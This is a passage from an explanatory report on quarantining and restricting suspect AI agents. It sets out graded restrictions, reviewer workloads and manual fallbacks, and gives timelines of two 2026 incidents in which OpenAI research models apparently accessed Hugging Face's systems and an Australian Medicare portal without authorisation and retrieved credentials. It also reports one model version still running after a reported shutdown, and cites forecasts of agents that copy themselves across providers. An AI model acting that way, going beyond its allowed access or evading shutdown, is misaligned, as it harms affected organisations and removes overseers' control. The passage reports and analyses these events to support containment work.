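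### Restricting an agent before isolating it

When the evidence against an agent is weak, a company can respond with a restriction less disruptive than full isolation. Reid and colleagues want human overseers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to a tool, roll back actions it has prepared but not completed, or switch the work to manual. They warn that without such powers, people can approve what agents do but can't meaningfully intervene.

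After the first alarm, the company might hold the invoice agent's payments and remove its right to change bank details, but let it keep matching invoices against orders. If a second check also flags the agent, the company isolates it fully. With the numbers above, 2,089 agents would lose some permissions, and 101 of them would then lose all access. About 1,979 sound agents would keep doing part of their work, and nine compromised agents that the second check missed would keep running under restrictions.

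If a restriction prevented 80% of the harm with a tenth of the disruption of isolation, it would be worthwhile once the harm from a compromised agent reached about three times the cost of stopping a sound one, rather than the 22 times needed to justify isolation. The 80% and the tenth are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own figures. The example shows why a company might restrict agents on evidence too weak to justify isolating them.

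Graded restrictions give a compromised agent more time to do harm. An agent that has lost the right to change records can still copy them. If it reads one customer record a second and the second check takes two hours, it can read 7,200 records. An attacker who controls the agent may also notice the restriction and hurry, or switch to another agent. Where a single action, such as giving someone administrator rights, could do serious harm, immediate isolation is safer even though most of the alarms will be false.

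Restrictions that rely on people can also take a lot of staff time. If each of the 2,089 agents makes five payments a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take about 174 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 22 people. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

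A company can switch to manual work only if someone still knows how to do it. If agents have handled every invoice for two years, the accounts department may have no one left who can run the payments by hand. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain those skills. They also suggest planting known errors among the items people review and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A company could test its quarantine the same way, by marking a harmless agent as suspect and timing how long it takes to stop the agent, its helpers and its queued work.

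### How long detection and containment took in 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have fairly detailed timelines. Both involved OpenAI models in internal training or evaluation, so they are an imperfect guide to fleets of ordinary business agents.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | From 9 July or earlier | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns of it | 20 July | Mid-August |
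| OpenAI contacts the affected organisation about it | 20 July | 10 September |
| The affected organisation learns of an intrusion | In the week of 13 July, through its own detection | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that the intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend and that the company detected this earlier in the week of publication. By then, the company had cancelled and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

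OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company's own systems, and by the next day OpenAI had found evidence that its agents might be responsible for the intrusion. It stopped the active evaluations shortly after it began investigating the alert. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of internal research models was shut down.

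Detection took much longer than the response. At least ten days passed between the first activity involving Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert. OpenAI connected the two events a day after the alert and reported the shutdown four days after it. A perfect stop switch would have shortened the incident by at most a few days.

An agent can take many actions during even a short delay. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, or about 350 an hour if they were spread evenly over 48 hours. The company used AI agents to analyse the record and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

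The Medicare case was slower at every stage. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and apologises for how it handled the response. The company's statement, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), says that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face incident, and that the review had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

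Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days later. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the access and nearly four more to notify the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and now thinks it should have shared early findings sooner.

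The agency lost time too. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Those steps took 12 days, but an on-duty contact with authority to act might have completed them in an hour.

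Late notification is a failure of containment. OpenAI says the model retrieved credentials from the service and wrote files to it. OpenAI could stop the model, but only Services Australia could change those credentials and check what the files had done, and it had no reason to do either until September.

Australia may make such notices compulsory. A government review recommended that it consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, including for incidents caused by agents, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Accepting this one commits the government only to considering such a rule. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A reporting deadline that starts when a company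 discovers an incident would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI discovered this breach.

Two cases can't establish how long isolation usually takes. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases record AI failures only after they become known, and that companies have reason to keep quiet about the rest. If a company stops a suspect agent within a minute, people outside the company will probably never hear of it.

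### Agents that outlast their shutdown

An operator can believe that an agent has gone when part of it is still running. In OpenAI's July response, staff reported that all work with the research models had been shut down. Six days later, the company found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own computers carefully, with help from outside experts. A company retiring an agent as a matter of routine will probably search less carefully.

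The survivor may be a copy of the model, but it may also be a scheduled job, a helper with its own token, or a second deployment that a colleague set up for testing. Such leftovers are hard to spot because they produce little traffic and people usually look for the busiest agents first. A company can keep watching for the retired agent's identifiers and credentials for some weeks. A login attempt is easier to interpret while the directory still contains the agent's name and sponsor, which is another reason to disable an identity before deleting it.

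Persistence is a larger problem when agents run outside the company's own systems. Reid and colleagues use "open environments" to mean settings where persistent agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority. The failures they examine include groups of agents that replicate and capture shared infrastructure. An operator could shut down the original agent and report it as retired in good faith while copies kept running elsewhere. The company's registry would then be wrong, and none of its switches would stop the copies.

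### Can one organisation's quarantine be enough?

According to Reid and colleagues, whether a suspect agent can be isolated in time depends on who governs the agents. When one organisation governs all of them, it can act on the whole system. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents and relies on the agreement to deal with the others. In open environments, there may be no such agreement. On this view, a company can quarantine its own invoice agent without outside help, but not a supplier's sales agent that has been passing the invoice agent false instructions.

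The essay in Hyperdimensional is more pessimistic about the future. The agents in the July incident stayed on OpenAI's computers and did not copy their models elsewhere. The essay predicts that later agents will, and that groups of them may use several companies' models and dozens of cloud providers, which would make them extremely difficult to dismantle. Today's best models may already have the necessary abilities, according to the essay. The July incident supports only part of this forecast.

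The July incident also shows that a quarantine can stop agents without repairing the damage they have done. OpenAI could stop the agents, but Hugging Face had to repair its own systems and replace its credentials. Hugging Face could not stop the agents itself, and for several days it did not know whose they were.

Most companies run their agents on computers they own or rent, so they can eventually stop the agents without anyone's permission. They need other organisations' help with whatever the agents have already sent out, such as Friday's payment, a message to a supplier's agent or a credential that a helper copied. An advance agreement could name a contact on each side who is always on duty and can act on a warning. It could also require each company to send the affected identifiers and credentials at once, before finishing its investigation. At 02:20, the company could then call the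 bank once to have the payment held, and explain the reason in the morning.
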